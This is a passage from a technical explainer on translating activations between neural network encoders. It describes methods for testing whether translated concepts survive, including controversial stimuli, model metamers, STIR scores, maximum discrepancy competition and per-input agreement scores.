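The translator caused at least part of the drop by blurring distinctions that both encoders make, though medical records may also be hard to tell apart. GTE and E5 are both built on the language model BERT, and their embeddings are similar enough to compare directly. Searching with untranslated GTE embeddings found the right E5 record 98% of the time, while searching with translated ones found it only 54% of the time.

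The closest thing to a concept test used 2,673 disease descriptions. Jha and colleagues embedded the descriptions with the receiver and checked whether any of the ten nearest to a translated record was correct. Across the 14 directions between encoders built on different language models, this succeeded for 20% of records on average, compared with 9% without translation and 89% with the receiver's own embeddings. Translation between these encoders therefore usually failed to preserve the concept of a disease. Jha and colleagues stress that few of these diseases appear in the training text, and that getting any of them right from leaked embeddings is a real threat to privacy.

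They also tested CLIP, an encoder trained partly on images, whose embeddings have 512 entries instead of 768. Translation from Granite into CLIP found the right text 35% of the time, compared with 72% from CLIP into Granite. Losing directions when translating into the smaller space would explain the difference, but CLIP's different training might also explain it.

It is hard to tell how much the cycle term contributes. Removing it from the GTE-to-GTR translator reduced accuracy from 91% to 0%, but so did leaving the training settings untuned. For one pair of unrelated encoders, only 3 of 15 random starts reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. Someone without matched texts would have to identify the good runs from the training terms alone.

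### The same task without a cycle term

*mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025) gets equal or better results on Natural Questions for nearly every pair, with a single matrix and no adversarial or cycle term. The method first sorts each encoder's embeddings into 20 clusters, then matches clusters across the two encoders by comparing how similar each cluster is to the others in its own encoder. It repeats this 30 times and uses the matched cluster centres as anchors for relative representations. It then pairs each sender embedding with the average of the 50 receiver embeddings whose relative representations are most similar to its own. A Procrustes fit to these approximate pairs gives a first map, and repeated matching and refitting improves it.

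Accuracy was at least 96% in all 20 directions, while vec2vec's lowest was 82%. A run takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar tested only on Natural Questions, so it isn't known whether the simpler map would do better on medical records.

These results also show that a translation can be good even when its cosine is modest. Dar subtracts the average embedding from every vector before translating, because that average makes up roughly 30% to 70% of a vector's length. After the subtraction, the cosines were only 0.49 to 0.71, but the right text was still nearly always the nearest.

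A round trip can't show whether Dar's matrix is right, because its inverse would return every embedding exactly, even in the rare runs where the method settled on a worse solution. *DuoJEPA* (2026) describes another translator, trained on unaligned spaces, that came close to a rotation but not to the best rotation between them. Reversing that rotation would not reveal the difference either.

### Which checks close the remaining gaps?

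A few matched pairs can rule out many wrong maps. In the striped and furry example, one input with activation $(3,1)$ in both networks excludes the swap, though an input with $(2,2)$ does not. *Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) proves that one random pair is enough under certain conditions. Besides matching the distributions, the map must be invertible and sparse, meaning roughly that each input entry affects only some of the output entries.

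They tested this by translating handwritten digits into the same digits rotated by 90 degrees. CycleGAN tended to produce a different digit, and its average pixel error was 0.60. Their method reduced this to 0.20 with one pair. They used ten pairs for a harder task, turning outlines into rotated pictures of shoes. One pair will often be too few for translating between two networks, because a typical rotation of an activation space mixes every entry with every other, which breaks the sparsity condition.

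A sensible order of checks starts with those that need the least data:

1. Run the round trip from both ends, then repeat it with slight noise added to the translated activations. This finds lost directions and information hidden in tiny variations.
2. Compare the translated activations as a group with the receiver's own activations on similar inputs. This finds activations that the receiver would never produce, and the inputs don't have to match.
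3. Run the same inputs through both networks and measure the concept disagreement. This finds swapped or reversed concepts, unless the concepts always occur together in those inputs.
4. Add labelled pairs of inputs that separate the concepts, such as a red square with a red circle, or something striped but not furry with something furry but not striped. The labels also show whether the receiver's own score is right.
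5. Repeat the concept comparisons on inputs from the domain where the translation will be used. Agreement on Wikipedia text says little about medical records.

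## How can inputs be constructed on which two networks disagree?

A tester can construct inputs on which two networks disagree by freezing both networks and changing an image's pixels step by step until their responses differ. This search nearly always succeeds between ordinary image classifiers, so finding a disagreement shows little by itself. The most informative result is a pair of inputs that produce the same activation in the sender but different concept scores in the receiver, because no translation map, however flexible, can be right on both.

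### Pairs with the same sender activation

Suppose the inputs $x$ and $x'$ both have the sender activation $a$. A translation map $T$ takes only the sender's activation as input, so it returns $T(a)$ both times, and the translated concept score is the same number $t=w\cdot T(a)$. The receiver's own scores are $r$ and $r'$, and the gap between them is $g=|r-r'|$. Going from $r$ to $r'$ by way of $t$ can't be shorter than going directly, so

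$$g\;\le\;|r-t|+|t-r'|\;=\;D(x)+D(x')$$

For every map, the concept disagreements on the two inputs add up to at least $g$, so at least one of them is at least $g/2$. This holds whether or not the map is affine and whatever data it was fitted to, so neither a larger map nor more data can lower this bound. The best compromise is a score halfway between $r$ and $r'$, which is off by $g/2$ on both inputs.

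For the sender that encodes only colour, a red circle and a red square form such a pair. The receiver's shape scores for the two inputs are +1 and −1, so $g$ is 2 and every map is off by at least 1 on one of the inputs.

In real networks a search usually reaches only nearly equal activations. Let $\varepsilon$ be the distance between $h_S(x)$ and $h_S(x')$, and suppose the translated score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. (For an affine map with matrix $M$, $L$ is the length of $M^{\top}w$.) The two translated scores can then differ by up to $L\varepsilon$, which weakens the bound:

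$$\max\{D(x),D(x')\}\;\ge\;\frac{g-L\varepsilon}{2}$$

With $g=2$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $L=5$, the map is off by at least 0.975 on at least one of the two inputs. It could be right on both only if $L$ were at least 200, and then a disturbance of 0.01 in the sender's activation could move the score by 2. A nearly equal pair therefore rules out maps with a moderate slope, but not steep ones. The sender may still encode the concept very faintly, in a low-variance direction where least-squares maps are least reliable.

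Many inputs usually produce almost the same activation. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) counts the directions in which a tiny change to the input leaves the activation unchanged. If the input has $d$ entries and the activation responds to $r$ independent directions, there are $d-r$ such directions. The paper studies graph neural networks, but the formula holds for any smooth function. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 has 512, which leaves at least 2,560 directions. The receiver's concept score changes along some of them unless all the directions it responds to are among the 512 or fewer that affect the sender, which would be very unlikely for separately trained networks. The search therefore has to establish how large the disagreement can get, and on what kind of image.

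Holding the receiver's activation fixed instead gives a weaker test, because a good map may discard the same information the receiver discards. The test can still show that a particular map is inaccurate. If the receiver's scores for two inputs are equal but the translated scores differ by $k$, the map is off by at least $k/2$ on at least one of the inputs.

### Controversial stimuli

Software testers have long had a similar problem, because they often don't know the right output for a new input. In differential testing, they run several programs meant to do the same job and look for inputs on which the outputs differ. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), a survey, describes *DeepXplore* (2017) as the same idea applied to neural networks. DeepXplore changes an input by gradient ascent to increase both the differences in behaviour between several similar networks and neuron coverage,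 the share of neurons that the test inputs activate. Users can add constraints so that the changes resemble, for example, different lighting or an object covering part of the picture. On average, its inputs achieved 34.4% higher coverage than random inputs and 33.2% higher than adversarial ones. However, a test can activate every neuron without involving the concept of interest.

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, dropped coverage and searched for the sharpest possible disagreement about labels. To find an image that network $A$ classifies as a 7 and network $B$ as a 3, their method works as follows:

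1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run it through both networks and compute the controversiality score
$$c(x)=\min\{\,p_A(7),\;1-p_A(3),\;p_B(3),\;1-p_B(7)\,\}$$
3. Change the pixels slightly in the direction that increases the score.
4. Repeat until the score stops rising, and keep the image if it reaches 0.75.

Here $p_A(7)$ is the probability, according to $A$, that the image contains a 7. The probabilities needn't add up to 1, since an image may contain several digits or none. If $A$ gives 0.9 for a 7 and 0.1 for a 3, while $B$ gives 0.8 for a 3 and 0.3 for a 7, the score is $\min\{0.9,0.9,0.8,0.7\}=0.7$, just short of the threshold. Because the score is the smallest of the four terms, the search can't succeed by making only one network confident. In practice, Golan and colleagues maximize a smoothed version of the minimum, to which all four terms contribute.

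The search can fail, for example if both networks assign exactly the same images to the two classes. If it finds an image that the networks label differently, at least one network must be wrong, whatever the image shows. Altering an image until one network changes its label doesn't guarantee an error, because a large alteration may also change what the image shows and make the new label correct. The search doesn't need correct labels, so people only have to judge the finished images.

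Golan and colleagues compared nine digit classifiers and showed 720 of the resulting images to 30 people. When both networks had learned only to separate the digits from one another, the images mostly looked meaningless. When one network classified by modelling what each digit looks like, the image was almost always a readable digit, and people saw the same digit as that network.

A controversial stimulus doesn't prove that a translation fails, because the search compares final labels and doesn't constrain the activations at the cut. Two networks may carry the same information about loops in a digit but use it differently in their later layers. The concept would then translate well even though the labels differ. A tester can treat these images as candidate failures, but has to measure $D$ on each.

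### Metamers

In the study of colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look identical to people. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, construct the equivalent for a network. They record the activation of a photograph $x$ at a chosen layer, start from white noise, and change the noise by gradient descent to solve

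$$\min_{x'}\;\frac{\lVert h(x')-h(x)\rVert}{\lVert h(x)\rVert}$$

They accept the result only if the two inputs' activations match far better than those of two random training images on three different measures, and the network gives both inputs the same label. In a network that processes its input in a single pass, matching one layer closely also matches every later layer, because the later layers receive only that layer's output.

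People sorted metamers from ten image networks into 16 categories. They recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and did little better than chance on those from the latest layers, although the networks classified these metamers as accurately as the original photographs. Networks trained without labels and networks trained to rely less on texture produced similar results.

Other networks also usually failed to recognise late-layer metamers of a standard ResNet-50. If the sender is such a network and is cut at a late layer, a photograph of a dog and its metamer have almost the same activation, but a typical receiver labels only the photograph as a dog. It is therefore easy to produce the kind of pair on which every moderate map fails. However, Feather and colleagues measured labels, not concept scores, and many of the metamers look like noise. Early-layer metamers closely resemble the original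 image, which suggests that a translation from an early cut is much less exposed to this problem.

Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, looked for metamers, images that match a photograph in several networks at once. Their search rotates through the networks, taking ten steps for each, for up to 40,000 steps. With a group of convolutional networks, the late-layer metamers became recognisable, as judged by other classifiers. With a group of ordinary vision transformers, they were neither recognisable nor natural-looking.

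The same method can test a translation that takes activations from several senders. If two inputs match in every sender but the receiver's scores differ, the $g/2$ bound applies to any map from the combined activations. The results for convolutional networks suggest that adding senders would remove many of the failures that occur with a single sender, at least in such networks.

### Identically represented inputs

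Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, turned such pairs into a measure of how two networks relate. They call $x$ and $x'$ identically represented inputs of a reference network if their activations differ by no more than a small fraction $\delta$ of the original's length. With the sender as the reference, they construct $x'$ in two ways. For an arbitrary one, they start from random pixels and minimise the distance between the sender's activations, much as in the metamer search. For an adversarial one, they also push the receiver's activations apart:

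$$\min_{x'}\;\lVert h_S(x')-h_S(x)\rVert-\lVert h_R(x')-h_R(x)\rVert$$

This objective accepts a mismatch of 1 in the sender if that moves the receiver by more than 1. A tester using the $g/2$ argument should therefore measure the remaining $\varepsilon$ for every pair.

The score, STIR (Similarity Through Inverted Representations), is the linear CKA between the receiver's activations on a set of images and its activations on their constructed partners. A score of 1 means the receiver arranges the partners just as it arranges the originals. Unlike ordinary CKA, STIR depends on which network is the sender.

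Nanda and colleagues applied it to the last hidden layer of ResNet-18s, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Some of the networks had undergone adversarial training, which for classifiers means training on images that were altered slightly to cause mistakes but kept their original labels. This is largely unrelated to the adversarial training in CycleGAN. The two values in a cell come from swapping the roles of the networks. In the last row, the ordinary network is the sender for the first value.

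| Pair of networks | CKA | STIR, arbitrary | STIR, adversarial | Same label on arbitrary partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both ordinary | 0.967 | 0.605, 0.562 | 0.085, 0.064 | 52.1%, 34.7% |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.937 | 0.934, 0.939 | 0.096, 0.078 | 89.1%, 90.1% |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405, 0.509 | 0.054, 0.070 | 14.0%, 55.5% |

The two ordinary networks differ only in their random starting parameters, and a CKA of 0.967 means that a rotation would map one network's activations almost exactly onto the other's. A map fitted on CIFAR-10 would pass any test on held-out CIFAR-10 images. On the constructed partners, it would still mostly produce the original image's label, because the sender's activation has hardly changed. The receiver, however, gives a different label in half to two thirds of cases. High CKA on ordinary images is evidently weak evidence that two networks will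 behave alike on other inputs.

Adversarial training removes most of this gap, but in a related comparison by Nanda and colleagues, it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 95.0% to 80.4%. Robustness to small changes is also not enough. When they trained ResNet-18s by three methods that gave similar robustness, most pairs trained by different methods had STIR scores of only about 0.5. Ordinary networks trained from different initializations also shared less at later layers than at early ones.

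STIR doesn't show which concepts the networks disagree on, because it combines 1,000 pairs into a single number. A score of 0.6 could reflect perfect agreement about stripes and none about fur. To get $g$ for a particular concept, a tester would compare the receiver's scores along $w$ on the same pairs.

### Searches without gradients

An evolution strategy needs only the outputs of the two networks, whereas following a gradient normally requires access to the inside of both. The commonly used version, CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidates from a bell-shaped distribution, scores each one, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the best candidates and draws again. It works poorly on thousands of separate pixels, so testers usually use it to search the inputs of an image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers (a code) into a picture. The generator also keeps the search close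 to the kind of pictures it learned to produce.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach within a single network. The method searches for images whose representation at one layer is as far as possible from that of a reference image, while keeping the activation of a single later unit unchanged. Because these two aims conflict, it ranks candidates by whether any other candidate is better on both. The same procedure could test a translation by changing the receiver's concept score while holding the sender's activation fixed.

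The matches it finds are loose. Across 77 output units of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the supposedly unchanged activation fell by 34% on average. That is tolerable for studying what a unit responds to, but in the bound above a large $\varepsilon$ can cancel all of $g$. The good results for adversarial training also depend on the layer at which the search moves images. At the pixel level, people and other networks recognised the robust network's images better than the ordinary network's, but this advantage shrank at deep layers, where testers are more likely to look for concepts.

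Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, ran CMA-ES on two networks at once. They chose four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers and gave each network in a pair its own target class, for instance "lion" for the first and "race car" for the second. The search then minimised

$$-\log p_A(\text{lion}\mid x)-\log p_B(\text{race car}\mid x)$$

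which is near 0 only if both networks are confident. A candidate had just 130 numbers: 128 for the generator's code and 2 for the mixture of the two classes that the generator should draw. They also limited the length of the code to 11.5, slightly above the typical length of about 11.3 in the generator's own training, to keep the search away from codes that the generator had rarely received.

### Searching for concept disagreement itself

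None of these objectives contains the quantity that matters most for a translated concept. The direct approach is to maximise $D$ and subtract a penalty $P(x)$ that grows as an input becomes less plausible:

$$\max_{x}\;\big|\,w\cdot(Mh_S(x)+b)-w\cdot h_R(x)\,\big|-\beta\,P(x)$$

The number $\beta$ sets the trade-off between disagreement and plausibility. If a generator produces the inputs, a limit on its latent code can replace the plausibility penalty.

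The result can depend on the penalty. In the shape and colour example, the map $(0.5,0.5)$ gives $D=|c-s|/2$. Among real pictures, $D$ is at most 1, which occurs when shape and colour are mismatched. If nothing stops the search from setting the colour to 101, a circle gives $D=50$. Both values reflect the same flaw in the map, but the picture that gives $D=50$ can't exist.

This search tests one map. A second version looks for a pair of inputs and tests many maps together:

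$$\max_{x,x'}\;\big|\,w\cdot h_R(x)-w\cdot h_R(x')\,\big|-\alpha\,\lVert h_S(x)-h_S(x')\rVert-\beta\,[P(x)+P(x')]$$

The first two terms are $g-\alpha\varepsilon$. By the bound derived earlier, any map whose translated score changes by at most $\alpha$ per unit of distance must have an error of at least $(g-\alpha\varepsilon)/2$ on one of the two inputs. The choice of $\alpha$ therefore determines which maps are ruled out.

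Running both versions would help identify the cause of a failure. If the first finds a large disagreement and the second finds almost none, the sender probably has the information, and a better map might recover it, such as one fitted on the inputs the search found. If the second also finds a large disagreement, refitting won't help unless the new map is extremely steep.

No published study appears to have run either search on translated concept scores, although one may exist under another name. Reznik and colleagues come closest in keeping the inputs plausible, but they used class probabilities and no translation map. The adversarial search by Nanda and colleagues compares activations, but it doesn't restrict inputs to plausible ones or target a particular concept.

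### Does a search that nearly always succeeds show anything?

One objection to these searches is that they would fail any pair of networks. The results from Nanda and colleagues support this, since adversarial STIR was below 0.1 for every pair, including the adversarially trained networks that scored above 0.93 on arbitrary partners. They concluded that the adversarial score is too pessimistic to be useful for comparing models. The count of 2,560 free directions also suggests that almost any two networks will disagree on some inputs.

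How plausible the inputs must be depends on the claim under test. One verified pair with a large $g$ refutes the claim that a map works on all inputs, even if both images look like static, but a pair of static-like images is irrelevant to the claim that the map works on photographs. A tester should therefore set the plausibility limit according to where the translation will be used before searching within it.

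Whether a search finds a disagreement is a better measure than how far it had to change the input. Nanda and colleagues measured how far they had to change an image to make two networks disagree. The average distance was about 8.6 for ordinary pairs and 16 to 17 for adversarially trained ones, which they took as support for STIR. Their mixed pair doesn't fit this pattern. Changing the robust network's activation while holding the ordinary network's fixed took the largest image change, 19.3, even though STIR in that direction was only 0.405. In the opposite direction, a change of 7.4 was enough, although STIR was higher, at 0.509. The distance seems mainly to reflect how hard it is to change the second network's activation, so a poor translation could look safe if the second network is robust.

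Searching for inputs on which networks disagree can distinguish them even when the search is tightly limited. Golan, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli*, trained six networks of the same design for different tasks and tested which best predicted how different two faces look to people. They generated faces with a 3D model and kept every feature within two standard deviations of the average face. No network clearly beat all the others on random faces or on pairs chosen to cover a wide range of differences. One network did on faces optimised to make the networks' predictions diverge, and it won again on a second optimised set. The researchers treat these scores as relative, not absolute, because the search selects the hardest faces.

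The winning network had learned to recover the settings of the same 3D face model, which may have favoured it. This makes it useful that *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) also optimises faces through a second generator, StyleGAN3. Its search averages the objective over ten slightly shifted presentations of the faces, which should favour disagreements that don't depend on the exact position of a few pixels.

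Feather and colleagues avoided such limits because an image prior can make a network's metamers look more natural than the network requires, hiding the difference the test is meant to reveal. When they added a smoothness penalty, people recognised more of the metamers, though still far fewer than natural images. A generator can also hide differences. The one Reznik and colleagues used was trained on ImageNet, so it would be unlikely to produce a convincing infrared image or tissue slide. If a search with it finds no disagreement, that is evidence only about ImageNet-like pictures. Selecting inputs from a collection of real images avoids the need for a generator, but can find only what the collection contains.

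Human judgements address a different part of the objection, whether the networks disagree about anything meaningful. Reznik and colleagues collected ten judgements on each of 1,008 images. All of the images produced the intended disagreement, and 991 came from the planned eight runs per combination of networks and classes, so the search succeeded almost as easily as a sceptic would predict. But people largely agreed with one another about what the images showed. A person's choice matched that of the majority of the other viewers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time, while the four networks matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images built to target them.

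The average agreement had to be 50% whatever people answered, because the two networks targeted by each image always chose opposite classes, so each answer agreed with exactly one of them. The informative result is that no targeted network did better than the rest. In a simulation where people's answers followed one network's predictions, that network would have scored about 86%. The images also caused trouble for seventeen other robust classifiers that the search had not targeted, which agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. That gap can't come from how the search paired its targets, but it is much smaller than the gap for the targeted networks, so part of what such a search finds is specific to the pair being tested.

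For a translated concept such as stripes, the tester would ask people whether each image shows stripes. If they agree that it does, but the translated score is low and the receiver's is high, the translation has lost a concept that is present. If they agree with the translated score instead, the receiver is wrong, and a more faithful map would have reproduced its mistake. If they can't agree, the image may have no right answer, and the question has to allow for that. Reznik and colleagues made people choose between the two target classes, whereas Golan and colleagues let them give every class a low probability. People can't settle which score is right when a concept has no everyday name, as is the case for some concepts that researchers find in networks.

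## How can disagreements be found among real and rare inputs?

A tester can find disagreements by running both networks on a large collection of real inputs and ranking the inputs by how much the networks differ. People then need to judge only the top of the list. This method misses rare cases that aren't in the collection and inputs on which both networks make the same mistake.

### How many random inputs would it take?

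Suppose two networks disagree on a fraction $p$ of inputs. The chance that $n$ random inputs include no disagreement is $(1-p)^n$, or roughly $e^{-pn}$. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives

$$n\approx\frac{\ln 20}{p}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

Ordinary disagreements about labels are common enough to find this way. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of networks that had different training histories but matching accuracy. The two networks in a pair gave different labels on 3.06% of inputs, so about 100 random inputs would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one disagreement. A disagreement about something like the spotted zebra foal could be much rarer. If $p$ is 1 in 100,000, a 95% chance of seeing at least one case requires 300,000 random inputs, and the same chance of seeing at least ten requires about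 1.6 million.

A computer can calculate the concept disagreement $D$ on 300,000 photographs, because it needs only the two networks, not labels. People can't judge that many, so they need a way to choose which ones to look at. Suppose a ranking puts half of all disagreements in the top 1% of the collection. Disagreements are then 50 times as common there as in the whole collection, so 6,000 random inputs from the top 1% contain as many disagreements, on average, as 300,000 from the whole.

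The collection itself still has to be large. If a case occurs once in 100,000 photographs, a random collection of 168,000 has a 19% chance of not containing it.

### Maximum discrepancy competition

That was the size of the collection used by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *I Am Going MAD*, to compare eleven ImageNet classifiers. They gathered the photographs from Flickr, covering 200 of the ImageNet classes, and left them unlabelled. For each of the 55 pairs of classifiers, their method, called maximum discrepancy competition, works as follows:

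1. Run both classifiers on every photograph.
2. Keep the photographs on which each classifier gives its chosen label a probability of at least 0.8.
3. Rank these by how far apart the two labels are in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings. Differences near the top of the hierarchy count more, so "chihuahua" is much further from "watermelon" than from another breed of dog.
4. Take the top 30, with a limit on how many can share a predicted label.
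5. Ask people whether the photograph contains what the first classifier named, and whether it contains what the second named.

Five graduate students judged 1,650 photographs. A collection ten times larger would have needed no more judgements, because the number depends only on how many pairs of classifiers are compared and on the 30 photographs allotted to each pair. Exactly one classifier in the pair was right on 53.5% of the photographs, and both were wrong on 13.6%. Both were right on the other 32.9%, which can happen when a picture shows two things, such as guacamole in a mortar.

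The method separated classifiers that an ordinary test could not. VGG16BN and ResNet34 have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, 73.36% and 73.31%, but they came ninth and eleventh in the competition, with the deeper ResNet101 between them. The photographs also showed why some classifiers fail. Some errors involved reporting a snorkel with high confidence in an underwater scene that had none. Snorkels and underwater scenes usually occur together, and the classifiers had come to treat them as interchangeable, as with the red circles and blue squares.

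Wang and colleagues warn that the competition ranks classifiers only relative to one another and works best when they are all reasonably good. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) uses it to choose prompts for human judges of language models. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) uses it to test reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers.

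For a translated concept, a tester could rank the photographs by $D$ and ask people one question about each, such as whether it shows stripes. A photograph of guacamole in a mortar would then cause less trouble, because both scores are for the same concept. The confidence filter would need more care, because it removes borderline pictures and a network may well be unsure about a rare animal.

### A score for each input

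Ranking by $D$ requires a fitted map and a chosen concept. A tester who has neither can rank inputs by how differently the networks represent them as a whole. CKA gives only one number for the entire collection, but a tester can compare its two tables of similarities one row at a time. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) does exactly this. If $k_S(x)$ is the row of similarities between $x$ and every input in the collection according to the sender, and $k_R(x)$ is the receiver's row, the score for $x$ is

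$$\cos\big(k_S(x),\,k_R(x)\big)$$

An input scores low if it resembles different things in the two networks. The score also depends on what else is in the collection, and it compares only two networks at a time. Saha, He and Khosla (2026), in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, avoid both limits by rotating many networks into one shared space:

1. Run the same fitting inputs through all $N$ networks, and pad shorter activations with zeros so that all have the same length.
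2. Average the networks' activations for each input. These averages form the first template.
3. Rotate or reflect each network's activations to match the template as closely as possible, using the Procrustes solution.
4. Average the rotated activations to get a new template, and repeat from step 3 until the template hardly changes.
5. Keep the final rotations $Q_1,\dots,Q_N$, apply them to new inputs, and score each input by the average cosine over all pairs of networks:

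$$A(x)=\frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{p\ne q}\cos\big(Q_p h_p(x),\,Q_q h_q(x)\big)$$

If three networks have rotated activations of $(1,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ for a photograph, the pairwise cosines are 1, 0 and 0, so the photograph's score is 1/3. With only two networks, the procedure's target is the ordinary Procrustes fit between them.

Saha and colleagues fitted the rotations on 45,000 ImageNet images and tested them on another 5,000. In a pool of 21 networks trained with labels, an image's rotated activation was closest to the same image's activation in another network 64% to 87% of the time, depending on the network. Random guessing would succeed 0.02% of the time.

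Images with high scores mostly showed one clear, typical object, while low-scoring images tended to be cluttered, ambiguous or unusual. In a separate test on language models, low-scoring sentences included technical statements, fragments and web marketing text. Image scores were similar across very different pools of trained networks, such as convolutional networks and transformers, so images on which the networks in one pool disagree are good candidates for testing a pair of networks outside it.

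People can't easily pick out these images by eye. Saha and colleagues compared the scores with data on how easily people recognise, name and remember pictures of objects, and found no significant relationship with any of the three.

A low score may come only from directions unrelated to stripes, so the tester still has to measure $D$ for stripes on each low-scoring image.

### When a whole category is missing

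The scores depend on rotations, so they can fail on new kinds of input for the same reasons translation maps do. Saha and colleagues tested this by leaving all birds out of the fitting images and then scoring birds. The resulting scores were largely unrelated to the scores the birds got when the fitting images included birds. The same happened with animals. But fitting on birds alone ranked the birds in nearly the same order as fitting on everything.

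Presumably the other images do little to determine the rotation along the directions that distinguish one bird from another. A low score on an unfamiliar input may then reflect a wrong rotation rather than a real difference between the networks. This limits the method most on inputs that the fitting data lacks, which are the ones a tester most needs it for.

Saha and colleagues also report strong generalisation from ImageNet to THINGS, another collection of object photographs, with a correlation of about 0.99. That correlation compares how closely the different pools agree with one another on each collection, so it doesn't show that individual photographs get the right scores. Switching to THINGS, which contains everyday objects, is also a much milder change than a missing category.

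### Dispersion, language models and brains

Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, rank images by a closely related measure. They use generalised Procrustes analysis, which also alternates between rotating every network to a shared template and averaging. Before the fit, they centre each network's activations and scale them to the same overall size. The residual of network $i$ on input $x$ is then its distance from the template:

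$$r_i(x)=\lVert Q_i h_i(x)-t(x)\rVert$$

Here $t(x)$ is the template's vector for $x$. An image's dispersion is the average of its residuals. One odd network can dominate an average, so Hosseini and colleagues also tried a second summary, the image's position along the main direction in which the residuals vary together.

They applied this to four large vision transformers trained in different ways, using 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. They selected low-dispersion, high-dispersion and random sets of images, and measured how well the vision models' arrangement of each set matched the language models' arrangement of its captions. The match was up to twice as good for low-dispersion images as for the other sets. Both ways of summarising the residuals gave this pattern. Removing the quarter of images with the highest dispersion also improved the match for every pairing of a vision model with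 one of twelve language models, while removing the quarter with the lowest made it worse.

The choice of test images could therefore make a translation between pictures and text look much better or worse. Reporting $D$ separately for low- and high-dispersion images would show this effect.

The ranking is a weaker guide to how any one network will behave. Hosseini and colleagues computed dispersion from three of the vision models and checked whether it predicted how far the fourth was from their template. The correlations ranged from only 0.21 to 0.43, so dispersion explained at most 18% of the variation. They also fitted the rotations on the same 1,024 images they scored. Each activation has at least 1,280 entries, and with fewer images than entries, the fit can hide some real disagreement. Saha and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring images they had left out of the fit.

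Comparisons with human brains give less clear results. *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) divided inputs by how well networks agreed on them. According to Saha and colleagues' summary, networks and brains also diverged on the inputs where networks disagreed most. In their own study, Saha and colleagues treated brain regions in four people as if they were networks, using scans taken while all four looked at the same 1,000 images. The images on which the brains agreed were mostly different images from those on which networks agreed.

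These results are compatible, because the first compares networks with brains and the second compares brains with one another. People's brains may respond similarly to a cluttered kitchen that different networks represent differently. Noise in the scans could also weaken the second comparison, although scores from neighbouring brain regions agreed.

### Predicting disagreement from one network

All of these scores require running several networks on each input. A system that uses a translated concept may have only the sender available while it is running, so it would help to recognise a risky input from the sender's activation alone. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, tested whether this is possible. (In the film *Rashomon*, witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.)

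They first measured agreement without any rotation. For each image, they found its 50 nearest neighbours among the 1.28 million ImageNet training images in each network. A network's agreement score for an image is the share of these neighbours that are also neighbours in another network, averaged over the other networks. If CLIP shares 30 of its 50 neighbours with one network and 10 with another, its score is 0.4. They then trained a small network to predict this score from CLIP's activation alone, and did the same for two other vision models, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained with labels.

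On 100,000 ImageNet test images, the correlation between predicted and measured agreement was 0.71 to 0.75, so the prediction explains about half of the variation. Ma and colleagues then applied the CLIP predictor to other images without retraining it:

| Test images | Correlation between predicted and measured agreement |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.737 |
| New photographs of the same classes (ImageNet-V2) | 0.710 to 0.720 |
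| Drawings, sculptures and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | 0.512 |
| Aircraft, the best of nine other datasets | 0.661 |
| Satellite images, the worst of the nine | 0.405 |
| ImageNet with the lightest added noise | 0.726 |
| ImageNet with the heaviest added noise | 0.394 |

The predictor is therefore least reliable on some of the inputs that differ most from its training data. On satellite images, it explains only 16% of the variation. The measured score may also be less meaningful for these images, because it depends on which ImageNet photographs each network places closest to each one.

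Part of the success could come from using CLIP in both the input and the score. When Ma and colleagues used CLIP's activation to predict agreement among three other networks, the correlation was 0.578. CLIP's activation evidently contains some information about which images other networks disagree on too.

A tester could train the same kind of predictor on $D$, but it couldn't distinguish inputs that the sender encodes identically. Suppose the sender encodes only colour, the map translates every red object as a circle, and 1 red object in 10,000 is a square. The disagreement is 0 on a red circle and 2 on a red square. Both have the same activation, so the predictor has to give both the same value. The best value on average is 0.0002, so it would never flag the red square. Even if the sender does encode the difference, predicting such a rare case correctly barely lowers the average error that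 the predictor is trained to reduce.

### Missing inputs and shared errors

Suppose a tester computes $D$ on all 168,000 photographs in the Flickr collection and finds no large value. If the photographs were a random sample of the inputs the system will receive, the $3/p$ rule would give 95% confidence that large disagreements occur on fewer than about 3 inputs in 168,000, or 1 in 56,000. But Wang and colleagues gathered the collection class by class, so it isn't a random sample, and it provides no evidence about infrared images or tissue slides. A tester can deliberately collect the missing kinds of input or construct inputs that no collection contains.

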